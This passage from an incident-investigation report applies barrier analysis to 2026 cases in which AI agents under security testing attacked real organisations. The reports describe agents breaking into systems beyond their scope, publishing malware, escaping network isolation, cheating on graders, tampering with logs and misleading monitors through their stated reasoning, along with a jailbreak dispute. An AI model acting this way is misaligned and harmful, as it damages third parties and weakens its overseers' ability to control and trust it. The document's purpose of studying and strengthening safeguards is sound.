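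The reporter first chooses the work that was under way, which selects a bow-tie, and then the scenario, which selects a path from a threat to a consequence. On the form, the reporter marks each barrier on that path as having functioned, failed or not applied, and answers a question written for each barrier that failed. If the barrier was restricted access to an area where a crane was lifting loads, the reporter might say whether nobody had closed off the area or someone had ignored the restriction. The software adds each answer to the bow-tie, so managers can see which barriers fail most often.

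An AI company could use the same form for blocked connections, missed test prompts and complaints from users. The form should offer all six states, because with only three a reporter cannot distinguish a classifier that misread an answer from one that someone had switched off. Each barrier also needs the same name in every report. Wolters Kluwer notes that investigators often describe barriers too specifically to match them to the bow-tie. An entry such as "The filter missed a Portuguese bug report on Tuesday" should count towards the report filter's record, with the language as a detail.

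A shared name also helps when one barrier protects several systems, as in NASA's safety architecture. *Enhanced Lessons Learned Approach from the Bscat Investigation Approach* (2014) describes software that shows a barrier's failure on every bow-tie that includes the barrier and automatically warns the people responsible.

The evidence that such records prevent accidents is limited. Verschoor and Zitman worked for CGE, the company that developed SIR, and report no trial of it. They cite studies from several industries in which more near-miss reporting was associated with fewer injuries, including serious ones, but those studies support near-miss reporting in general rather than SIR in particular. McCulloch, also at CGE, shows charts in which a barrier's performance improves after a repair project, but generated the data for demonstration.

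Verschoor and Zitman also discuss objections to incident reporting. Critics warn that it can fail when organisations concentrate on counting incidents instead of analysing them. James Reason, who developed the Swiss cheese model, argued that data on near misses are too noisy and arrive too late, and preferred to audit management decisions. Verschoor and Zitman reply that a company can record audit results on the same bow-tie. Their case still depends on near misses and accidents having largely the same causes, which is doubtful for deliberate misuse of AI. Failed attempts by a thousand curious users to get past a classifier may reveal little about how a skilled attacker would succeed.

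There is better evidence that sorting many reports into a common structure reveals patterns. Nelson's *A Framework for Identification of Lessons Learned from Offshore Operational Data* describes a study for NASA of 200 reports from 1991 and 1992 of aircraft with automated cockpits straying from their assigned altitude. Researchers removed the reports in which automation had played no part and placed the rest on a diagram of the crew's tasks and the barriers that could fail. They also used gaps in the diagram to write follow-up questions for the people who had submitted 15 of the reports.

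By far the largest group of errors occurred while crews were setting the autopilot for a change of altitude. Nelson reports that pilots relied on the automation to monitor the flight as well as control it, so they had stopped watching for deviations. The pattern across reports suggested that training and cockpit displays also contributed, whereas an investigator reading only one report might have blamed an inattentive pilot. The sample was small and not necessarily representative, and the study did not test whether the suggested changes reduced errors.

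*An Ounce of Observation, a Pound of Prevention* (2016) describes a similar exercise at a nuclear power facility. Analysts counted how often each barrier on a generic bow-tie had failed across a set of incidents and near misses, and used the counts to decide which barriers to strengthen. The summary does not report whether incidents became rarer afterwards. An AI company that keeps such a record can get some evidence of whether a repair worked by planting the same kinds of test requests before and after it. This measures the barrier directly, without waiting for incidents to decline.

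## Worked example: AI agents that reached real systems during security tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during security tests. Its reports are detailed enough to assign a state to most of the safeguards. They also show how much a developer's explanation of an incident can change in six weeks. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported similar incidents that summer, but the state of one barrier, isolation from the internet, differed from its state in Anthropic's incidents.

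### The four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, which builds such exercises for Anthropic, made the test environments. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the test machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

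The details in the table come mainly from a longer report in September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

| Model | What it did to real systems | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took administrator control of another organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | The model used up its allowance of text |
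| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, copied user data and, in one run, deleted a user's account | The company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database with credentials that one of them leaked | The session timed out |
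| Internal research model | Broke into one unrelated company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Each of the seven runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with other agents, hidden their actions or pursued any goal beyond the exercise.

### The bow-tie for the tests

The hazard is a model that has been told to break into computers and runs for many hours without the filters used in Anthropic's public products. A suitable top event is "the model connects to a real system outside the exercise".

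In three of the incidents, the threat was an exercise that the model could not complete. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, the research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and Opus 4.7 had attacked the right target for most of its run without finding the flag. All three models then looked elsewhere. For Mythos 5, the threat was a document inside the exercise that suggested a route through PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Anthropic is unsure whether the designers intended that solution.

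The table assigns a state to each safeguard. Anthropic's reports do not include a safety case for these tests, so most of the claims in the last column are reconstructions.

| Safeguard | State | Evidence | Claim affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Absent | The test machines had live internet access, although Anthropic intended to isolate them | The test environment is sealed |
| Checks before the run | Absent or never planned (inferred) | Neither company knew that the machines were online | Someone confirms the seal before a test (inferred) |
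| Limits in the prompt | Absent or never planned (inferred) | No prompt stated which systems the model could attack | The model knows the limits of the exercise (inferred) |
| Live monitoring | Absent or never planned (inferred) | Nobody noticed the attacks while they were happening | Staff can stop a test that goes wrong (inferred) |
| Production classifiers | Removed on purpose | Anthropic ran the models without them to measure their full abilities | Testing without classifiers is safe if the environment is contained |
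| The model's own restraint | Failed | All four models attacked real systems, and only one stopped by itself | The model behaves well when other safeguards fail |
| PyPI's removal of the package | Held for later users, insufficient for the first 15 systems (inferred) | PyPI removed the package in under an hour | None of Anthropic's |
| Detection by the affected organisations | Failed or absent (unknown which) | The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing | None of Anthropic's |

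Network isolation was an absent barrier rather than a failed one, because the models had nothing to break through. The immediate cause was a misconfiguration, and the context was the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The remedies Anthropic later announced suggest a weakness in the wider system: nobody was required to verify the isolation before a test began.

Checks, prompt limits and live monitoring have a double entry because the reports do not show whether anyone had planned them. Anthropic wrote in July only that all three might have helped. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic asked outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify isolation before every evaluation, state what is in and out of scope, and run a monitor that can end the exercise. This should make later investigations easier, because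 investigators can mark any of these practices absent if it is missing from a test they cover.

The check before the run and the limit in the prompt would not normally have their own boxes on the diagram, because the check supports the isolation barrier and the limit supports the model's restraint.

With live monitoring, even a slow human response could have stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package. It decided to publish at about its 70th action and succeeded at about its 1,400th, after spending most of the session trying to open the necessary accounts. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

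Anthropic wrote that testing without its usual safeguards is safe only if the test is appropriately contained. Its decision to remove the production classifiers therefore depended on the isolation, and without it Anthropic was running the models outside its own stated conditions. Switching the classifiers back on would not be a practical fix. They would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic replayed, but also the exercises themselves, in which the models are told to carry out a cyberattack.

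One false belief weakened several safeguards. Because Anthropic thought the environment was sealed, it accepted the risk of running without classifiers and told the models that they had no internet access. That statement gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Isolation, classifiers and the model's restraint all depended on somebody having checked the network, even though a bow-tie would show them as three separate barriers. To address part of this problem, the August practices call for testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording remains a valid instruction even if the isolation is missing.

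In the incident with the early Opus 4.6, investigators could easily overlook another safeguard, the command for ending the exercise. The model tried to use it after losing its target, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's software stopped it from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It had detected the problem and decided to stop, but the "act" step was missing. A working command would probably have ended the run before the model entered anyone else's system.

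PyPI's removal of the package shows why investigators should assign a barrier a separate state for each path. For people who might have installed the package later, the barrier held. For the first 15 systems, which had already run the package, the removal came too late. Anthropic mentions no promise by PyPI to remove malware faster than it did, so "insufficient" fits that path better than "failed". Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages in sandboxes to inspect them. One company's scanner still leaked its credentials, so the sandbox did not fully protect that company.

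### The same barrier at OpenAI and AISI

All three organisations were testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks, and all had switched off some safeguards for the tests. Isolation from the internet did not stop the agents in any of the three cases, but each organisation needed a different fix.

| Organisation | State of isolation | Reason | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Absent | A wrong configuration left the test machines online | Verify isolation before every test |
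| OpenAI | Failed | Agents exploited an unknown flaw in a shared software service | Add a second, independent layer of network isolation |
| AISI | Removed on purpose | AISI gave the agents internet access to make the test realistic | Justify internet access for each test and restrict it more finely |

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service. OpenAI reports that they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in this service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their test. They downloaded four private code repositories.

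Investigators could disagree about the barrier's state here, depending on how the diagram is drawn. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got around them through the package service. If the network controls have their own box, they worked as specified but were insufficient. If the diagram shows isolation as one barrier with several parts, that barrier failed, because the package service was part of the boundary and was supposed to give agents packages without internet access.

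OpenAI also had live monitoring that raised alarms before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to a security test, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the package service crashed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, blocked the vulnerable routes and restarted the security tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were reaching the internet through a different flaw.

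The monitoring had therefore detected the problem but failed at the "decide" step, so more sensitive alarms would not have helped much. The quick restart also shows that fixing the flaw behind one failure is not enough to justify claiming again that agents cannot reach the internet. Agents had just found one unknown vulnerability, so OpenAI had reason to expect another.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. Detection by the affected organisation therefore worked better here than in Anthropic's incidents, but it came too late to prevent the theft.

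Unsolvable tasks appear to have been a threat at OpenAI too. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These were 22% of all the tasks, but 93% of the ones the agents discussed on an improvised message board inside the package service.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with several models. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

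AISI acknowledges that it removed this barrier because it had judged internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because such instructions had not previously seemed necessary.

AISI's sandbox was also meant to separate the agents from the institute's own systems. No agent tried to break through that boundary, so its state is "not challenged", although AISI lists this among the factors that limited the damage.

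The maintainer, who refused the malicious code, was the barrier that held. AISI's general security monitoring also caught the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than on any technical barrier.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic reasoned that the prompts had told the models they were offline, so it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

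Under this explanation, the models' restraint counts as an insufficient barrier because it relied on false information. The repair would correct the prompt and the network without changing the model.

Even in the July report, a mistaken belief that everything was simulated cannot explain all the facts. Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that it had reached a real company, then continued, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

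On 31 August Anthropic wrote that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It also reported preliminary findings that the models showed motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. By 9 September the company was calling these problems biased reasoning and recklessness, and had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. This conclusion changes the state of the models' restraint from insufficient to failed, and adds better training to the list of repairs.

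Anthropic acknowledged in September that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. Its new evidence came from several methods. In one, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident separately, without the history of the run. The copies were able to recognise a real system, and judged 79% of the results to be evidence of one. During the incident, while the model was trying to complete the exercise, it had clearly read new evidence that way in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions.

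Other evidence suggested that the stated belief had little influence on Mythos 5's actions. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged those signs more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weak hints of unstated doubts, but Anthropic does not treat these hints as conclusive.

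The restraint of the other models failed in different ways:

- **Opus 4.7** accepted that the company was real but almost never questioned whether it had permission to attack it.
- **The internal research model** spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, reached the wrong conclusion and broke into a company's system. It stopped after recognising a real company's name, though replays suggest that this was a lucky outcome.
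- **The early Opus 4.6** did not describe its surroundings as simulated. It treated other organisations' machines as part of the exercise and never asked whether it was allowed to attack them. Anthropic has studied this case less closely.

In July Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its most recent model had stopped by itself. That argument was based on a single run, and the replays weakened it.

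Anthropic also looked for a cause in its training. It found no single cause, but it did find a decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, only one of which practised on tasks that reward respecting boundaries, for example by accepting that a task is impossible. Staff found the version without these tasks much more usable, and it scored only slightly lower on alignment tests, so Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

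The September assessment kept the operational explanation. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Both findings can be true because the barriers were in series, so any one of them could have stopped the incidents.

Some caution about the new explanation is sensible because Anthropic was assessing its own models and used other AI models to classify much of the evidence. The company has more confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as 79% versus 1%, than in any single percentage.

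### Searching for other incidents

None of the four incidents was discovered through an alarm. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and stopped its cyber evaluations the same day. It searched the records of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and by the next day had identified three incidents.

That search missed a set of records from other runs with internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for an outside investigation. They included records of the January incident with the early Opus 4.6, an attack that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

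Anthropic then searched a wider set of about 481 million records, which included training runs and tests unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in a second scan. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This result is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of the search. A search that detected only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, assuming each detection is independent. The search could also have repeatedly missed one kind of incident, such as those whose records showed no obvious sign of internet access. Planting several hundred realistic records of break-ins among the others would give a better estimate of how many the search misses.

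The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs searched, or about one in 23,500. This rate is not a reliable measure of the models' restraint, because most of the other runs may never have given the model a reason to look beyond its target.

AISI's figures are closer to a failure rate, because its agents had internet access in every run. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). However, the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them.

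### METR's independent investigation

Almost all of this evidence comes from the organisations whose safeguards did not stop the agents, but METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has investigated the OpenAI incident from inside the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days there and describe the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

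In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the automatic scorer accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Such tampering matters for any barrier analysis that relies on an agent's own records, although OpenAI found that none of the tampering it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read.

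OpenAI defined the incident's scope as 7 to 13 July. This excludes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, even though they are the main evidence that OpenAI's monitoring failed at the "decide" step.

Anthropic announced in September that METR would also investigate its four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two organisations can extend it. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers were getting the same access to internal systems as employees.

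As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents. It has published two other reviews of Anthropic's work that readers could mistake for those findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's August risk report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) is about using AI to speed up AI research.

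With access to internal documents and staff, METR could replace several inferences in the barrier table with direct evidence. It could find out whether any rule had required Anthropic or Irregular to check the network before a test, which would settle whether that check was "absent" or "never planned". It could also have people who did not train the models judge whether the models' restraint failed or was insufficient.

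## Replaying an incident to test which safeguards would have stopped it

Investigators can often replay more of an AI incident than of a petrol spill, because the logs contain the text that the model and its safeguards read. They can run this text through a safeguard, including one that was switched off at the time. They can also restart the model from a chosen moment with one detail changed. Anthropic did both for three of its four incidents.

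If an agent deletes a database just after reading a vague instruction, the log shows the order of events but not whether the agent would have deleted the database anyway. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can distinguish a cause from a coincidence just by reading the record. Investigators need to replay the incident, change the suspected cause, and let the agent continue.

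### The but-for test

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the main legal test of whether an act caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened but for the act. For a failed barrier, investigators can ask whether the harm would have happened if that barrier had worked and nothing else had changed.

In the invented source-code leak, the report filter would have withheld the malicious bug report if its threshold had been 0.30, so the agent would never have read the instructions. Without the exception, the firewall would have refused the connection. If the transfer cut-off had counted the upload, it would have closed the connection after the first of the twelve megabytes. Connection approval is harder to replay because the on-call engineer now knows what happened. The company could instead plant the same request among routine ones and see how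 often other engineers reject it.

Under the but-for test, the filter and the firewall were therefore causes of the leak, the approval step may have been one too, and the cut-off was a cause of the leak's size. These findings do not conflict, because the barriers stand in series.

The but-for test can also fail to identify any cause. Suppose a monitor has to raise an alert before a separate program will halt the agent. During an incident, the alert threshold was too high and an engineer had disconnected the program. Lowering the threshold alone would not have prevented the harm, because the program was still disconnected, and reconnecting the program alone would not have helped because it would have received no alert. Neither fault therefore counts as a cause under the but-for test.

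Lawyers call this overdetermination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, English and American courts hold both people liable if each did something that was enough to cause the harm, but usually neither if both failed to prevent it. Most barrier failures are failures to prevent harm, so an investigator who copied this rule would dismiss both faults. Testing repairs in combination as well as individually avoids this. Combined tests are also needed when an agent has two ways out. At OpenAI, staff closed the agents' routes to the internet, and by the next day agents were using a different flaw.

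Testing repairs one at a time can also make each failure look too important. Suppose a filter and a firewall both fail, and repairing either one would have prevented the whole leak. The two failures then seem to account for 200% of it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) handles this problem with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. The paper applies it to an agent's steps, but it also works for barriers. The calculation starts with both barriers working and lets them fail one at a time. If the filter fails first, nothing leaks until the firewall fails, so all the blame is assigned to the firewall's failure. In the opposite order, it is all assigned to the filter's failure. Averaging the two orders assigns half to each.

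The Shapley value would also assign half the responsibility to each of the two faults in the monitor. But the company would have to repair both of those faults, whereas one repair would have stopped the leak. The Shapley value therefore doesn't show which repairs are enough.

### Restarting a model from a chosen moment

To restart a model, researchers cut the record shortly before the action they want to study, change one detail and let the model continue. The earlier steps should stay the same. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a paper on how agents manage the information they read, explains that if researchers rerun the whole task, the agent may act differently for reasons unrelated to the change. The restarted model also needs a substitute for the real systems it attacked. In its longer replays, Anthropic had a Claude model simulate the tools' replies.

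Models choose their words partly at random, so a single replay proves little. Researchers need to replay both the changed and the unchanged record many times. Without the unchanged version, they might credit a repair with a success that the agent would have had on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this comparison to test how well AI models diagnose failed agents. They restore the moment before a chosen step, replace one action and let the same agent continue. Their score is:

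*causal repair = success rate after the corrected action − success rate after the original action*

If the agent succeeds in four of five restarts with the correction and one of five without it, the causal repair (the difference between the two success rates) is 60 percentage points. On 62 failed runs of simulated office work, the best of 13 models scored 51.3 points. When Canale and Soulis made a strong model correct the last step instead of a step it chose, its score fell by 17.1 points, which is another reason not to blame whatever was closest to the harm. A correction can score well without addressing the earliest cause.

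In one set of Anthropic's replays, researchers restarted the internal research model at the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped, and let it take up to ten actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of replays. When they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped every time. But a neutral opening also raised the rate, to 14%, so writing part of the model's reasoning may have had some effect regardless of content. That makes 14% a fairer baseline than 5.5% for judging the effect of the statement.

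Where the replay starts also affects the result. Suppose an agent looks up a customer's order, decides to obey a malicious email and then sends a file to a stranger. Restarting the agent before the lookup also lets it decide again, so the harmless lookup can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which restarting still clearly changes the outcome. In this example, that step is the decision if the agent always sends the file after deciding to. Shah has tested this rule only on simple simulations in which the true cause was known.

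Outside investigators cannot replay an incident unless they can run the model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be allowed to run the model and analyse training data.

### Checking the replay against the record

A replay is only useful if the restored system behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of an AI model. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed these differences. They occurred because the saved files did not include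 the position of the random number generator, which determined when a tool would fail. Restoring that position removed every difference.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) repeated the recorded commands of 71 failed agent runs. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the record in their printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before each step raised this to 68. Most of the original mismatches were only in the printed text, such as a login's expiry time. However, in four runs the printed text and test results matched but the database contents differed.

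Investigators should therefore first replay the incident unchanged and report which parts they compared. Shah notes that the outputs of a model running on a provider's servers can vary even with its randomness set to zero, so an exact match may be impossible. If so, investigators can measure how often the original behaviour recurs.

### Running the incidents past Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic ran the records of three incidents through safeguards that had not been in use during the tests. It left out the incident with the early Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the share of turns or actions that each safeguard flagged.

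| Safeguard | Effect of a flag | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Ends the session | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto-mode classifier | Blocks one action | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | Identifies the action afterwards | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident (no percentage given) |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | Identifies the action afterwards | About 50% | No figure given | None |

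These percentages are not directly comparable because a flag has a different effect in each row. A single flag from a cyber classifier would have ended the session, so even a rate of 1% could have been enough. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, blocks the action, gives the agent the reason and lets it continue. After three denials in a row, it prompts the user. The offline monitor reviews records afterwards, so it cannot stop the action it flags.

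#### Cyber classifiers

Anthropic tested three versions of its cyber classifiers on the full records, and all three reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), during the instructions. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Reacting to the instructions is no evidence that a classifier would recognise an attack on a real company, so Anthropic also scored the models' actions without the instructions. This second scoring produced the figures above 40%.

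Many of the flagged turns came before the models had reached the internet, so the classifiers would have ended the permitted exercise too.

A safeguard that blocked everything would pass any replay of an incident, so investigators should also replay harmless runs. To test AI supervisors, Canale and Soulis mix 25 successful runs with 62 failures and subtract five points for every intervention.

#### Auto mode

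Blocking 66% of Mythos 5's recorded actions might not have prevented 66% of the harm, because the model would have done something else after the first block, changing the rest of the run. Anthropic therefore restarted the models from some of the blocks.

After a block, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information. The research model rarely continued its attack after a block, but auto mode blocked so few of its actions that the model might have caused harm anyway. Auto mode may have blocked so few because it is instructed not to block intended exercises, and this run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise.

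Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped the attacks by Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, but would not reliably have stopped the one by the research model. The conclusion about Mythos 5 is less certain than the 66% figure suggests, because Anthropic ran only a limited number of restarts and did not establish how often the model could get around a block.

#### The offline monitor

The offline monitor uses another Claude model to look for sabotage and unusually reckless actions, then applies a second filter. It read Mythos 5's reasoning as well as its actions, and Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, and Anthropic judged that it would probably have missed the incident. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the same actions, which is strong evidence that the reasoning had misled it.

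A monitor that accepts an agent's explanation of its actions is only partly independent of the threat it is meant to stop, even if it runs on a separate model.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not work in every case. The monitor caught the research model's incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm. When the monitor was given only the actions and their results, it flagged nothing. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate flags from either version, though this would produce more false alarms.

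#### Safeguards built after the incidents

Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors, which can stop a run, reliably catch this behaviour. It described them in its 31 August post, after the incidents. The replay is evidence that the monitors would stop a similar attack, but it is no reason to mark them "absent" from the original incidents. Developers can fit a new safeguard too closely to the incidents they know about, so a test on incidents they had not seen would be more convincing.

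### Which part of the model's restraint failed

Anthropic had removed the classifiers from its tests but left the models' safety training in place. That training should have made Opus 4.7 notice that its target was a real company, check whether it had permission to attack, and stop if it did not. Marking the training as "failed" doesn't show which of these steps went wrong.

Researchers restarted Opus 4.7 with different clues in the record. The table shows how often it then acted against the real company.

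| Clue added | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, bypass a login or scan the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
| Registration record showing that the company's web address was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | About 67% |
| Banner on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| Note from the user forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

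The registration record made the company look more real but hardly changed the model's behaviour. Opus 4.7 already identified the company as real 89% of the time when researchers paused the run and asked. The two clues about permission had a large effect, so the model could stop when told that access was forbidden. The missing step was an unprompted check for permission. In the replays, the model's reasoning questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

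When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's system, it always answered that it had none. The model could recognise that it lacked permission but did not check this on its own, so training it to recognise real companies would have done little to prevent this incident. It would be better to list the permitted targets in the prompt and train the model to check that list.

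The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version, in which case the difference between 69% and 67% is a single replay. Zero in 48 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, so even the user's note might sometimes fail.

Researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing its malicious package. It mentioned that the internet might be real in about 11% of replays without added signs of this, and in about 88% with them. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays either way. When a message stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never tried to upload the package by the original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

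A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked, but its effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A rule stated once at the start of a run of nearly 1,900 actions may therefore be a weak safeguard. Software could repeat the rule during the run or, better, enforce it outside the model.

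A restart can also test a safeguard that was missing from the original incident. Researchers gave the internal research model a command for ending the exercise if its environment had broken, and promised not to penalise it for using the command. When they restarted it at the point where it found that its target had shut down, it gave up within four turns every time. When they restarted it later, after it had begun looking for another way to finish the task and was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

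Mythos 5's stated reasons were a poor guide to its actions. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than replays, because researchers have more experience interpreting that kind of evidence and small choices in a replay's design can affect the result. An investigator should report both kinds of evidence and run further tests if they disagree.

### From one action to a long run

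Many replays cover only the next action or a few after it, so even a perfect result does not show that a model will behave well for a whole run. Anthropic restarted newer models at the point where Mythos 5 had chosen its plan, and Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed every time. When restarted from the research model's record, however, it almost never declined. In a simulated exercise that Opus 5 began from scratch, it took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so that figure does not predict behaviour in ordinary use either.

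A different model restarted from the incident record also reads the original model's actions as its own. Even the original model may continue an attack partly because the record already contains harmful actions. A replay that starts after those actions cannot show whether the model would have begun the attack.

If the research model's 5.5% chance of stopping applied independently to every ten actions, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. The true figure could be much lower if replays that continue past ten actions are likely to keep going. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth, so investigators would need longer replays to estimate how much harm the model would have done.

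### What investigators can write after a replay

The wording of a finding should match what the replay tested.

| Result of the replay | What investigators can write | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard flags the recorded actions | This version would have flagged these actions | It would have prevented the harm |
| A safeguard blocks an action, and the restarted model rarely finds another route | It would probably have prevented this harm | It stops attacks of this kind |
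| Changing one detail clearly changes how often the model does harm | This detail influenced the model at this moment | It was the only cause |
| Changing one detail has no clear effect | The replays found no clear effect | The detail played no part |
| A new safeguard stops an old attack | It would probably stop a close repetition | It will stop the next incident |

The report should give the versions of the model and the safeguard, the restart point, the exact change and the number of replays. It should also include the result without the change and, for a safeguard, how often it blocked harmless work.

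A replay does not change what a barrier did during the incident. Anthropic's production classifiers are still recorded as "removed on purpose", even though they would have blocked all three attacks. An investigator could record the model's restraint in the Opus 4.7 incident as "failed" and add this note: "Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays, and in 23% when a banner forbade access. Evidence that the company was real had no clear effect. The main weakness was that the model did not check whether it had permission."

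## Worked example: a jailbreak that passes several layers of safeguards

In the security-test incidents, most barriers were missing or switched off, but in a public product a harmful request usually has to get past several working ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, and distinguishes three kinds. A minor jailbreak produces a normally blocked answer that is unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

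Investigators can't tell from the word "jailbreak" alone whether a barrier failed. They first have to ask what each barrier was supposed to stop. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this so sharply that two AI models went offline for over two weeks.

### Whether a barrier was breached: the Claude Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but has stronger safeguards so that the public can use it. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the findings. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive,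 Andy Jassy, also told the US Treasury Secretary.

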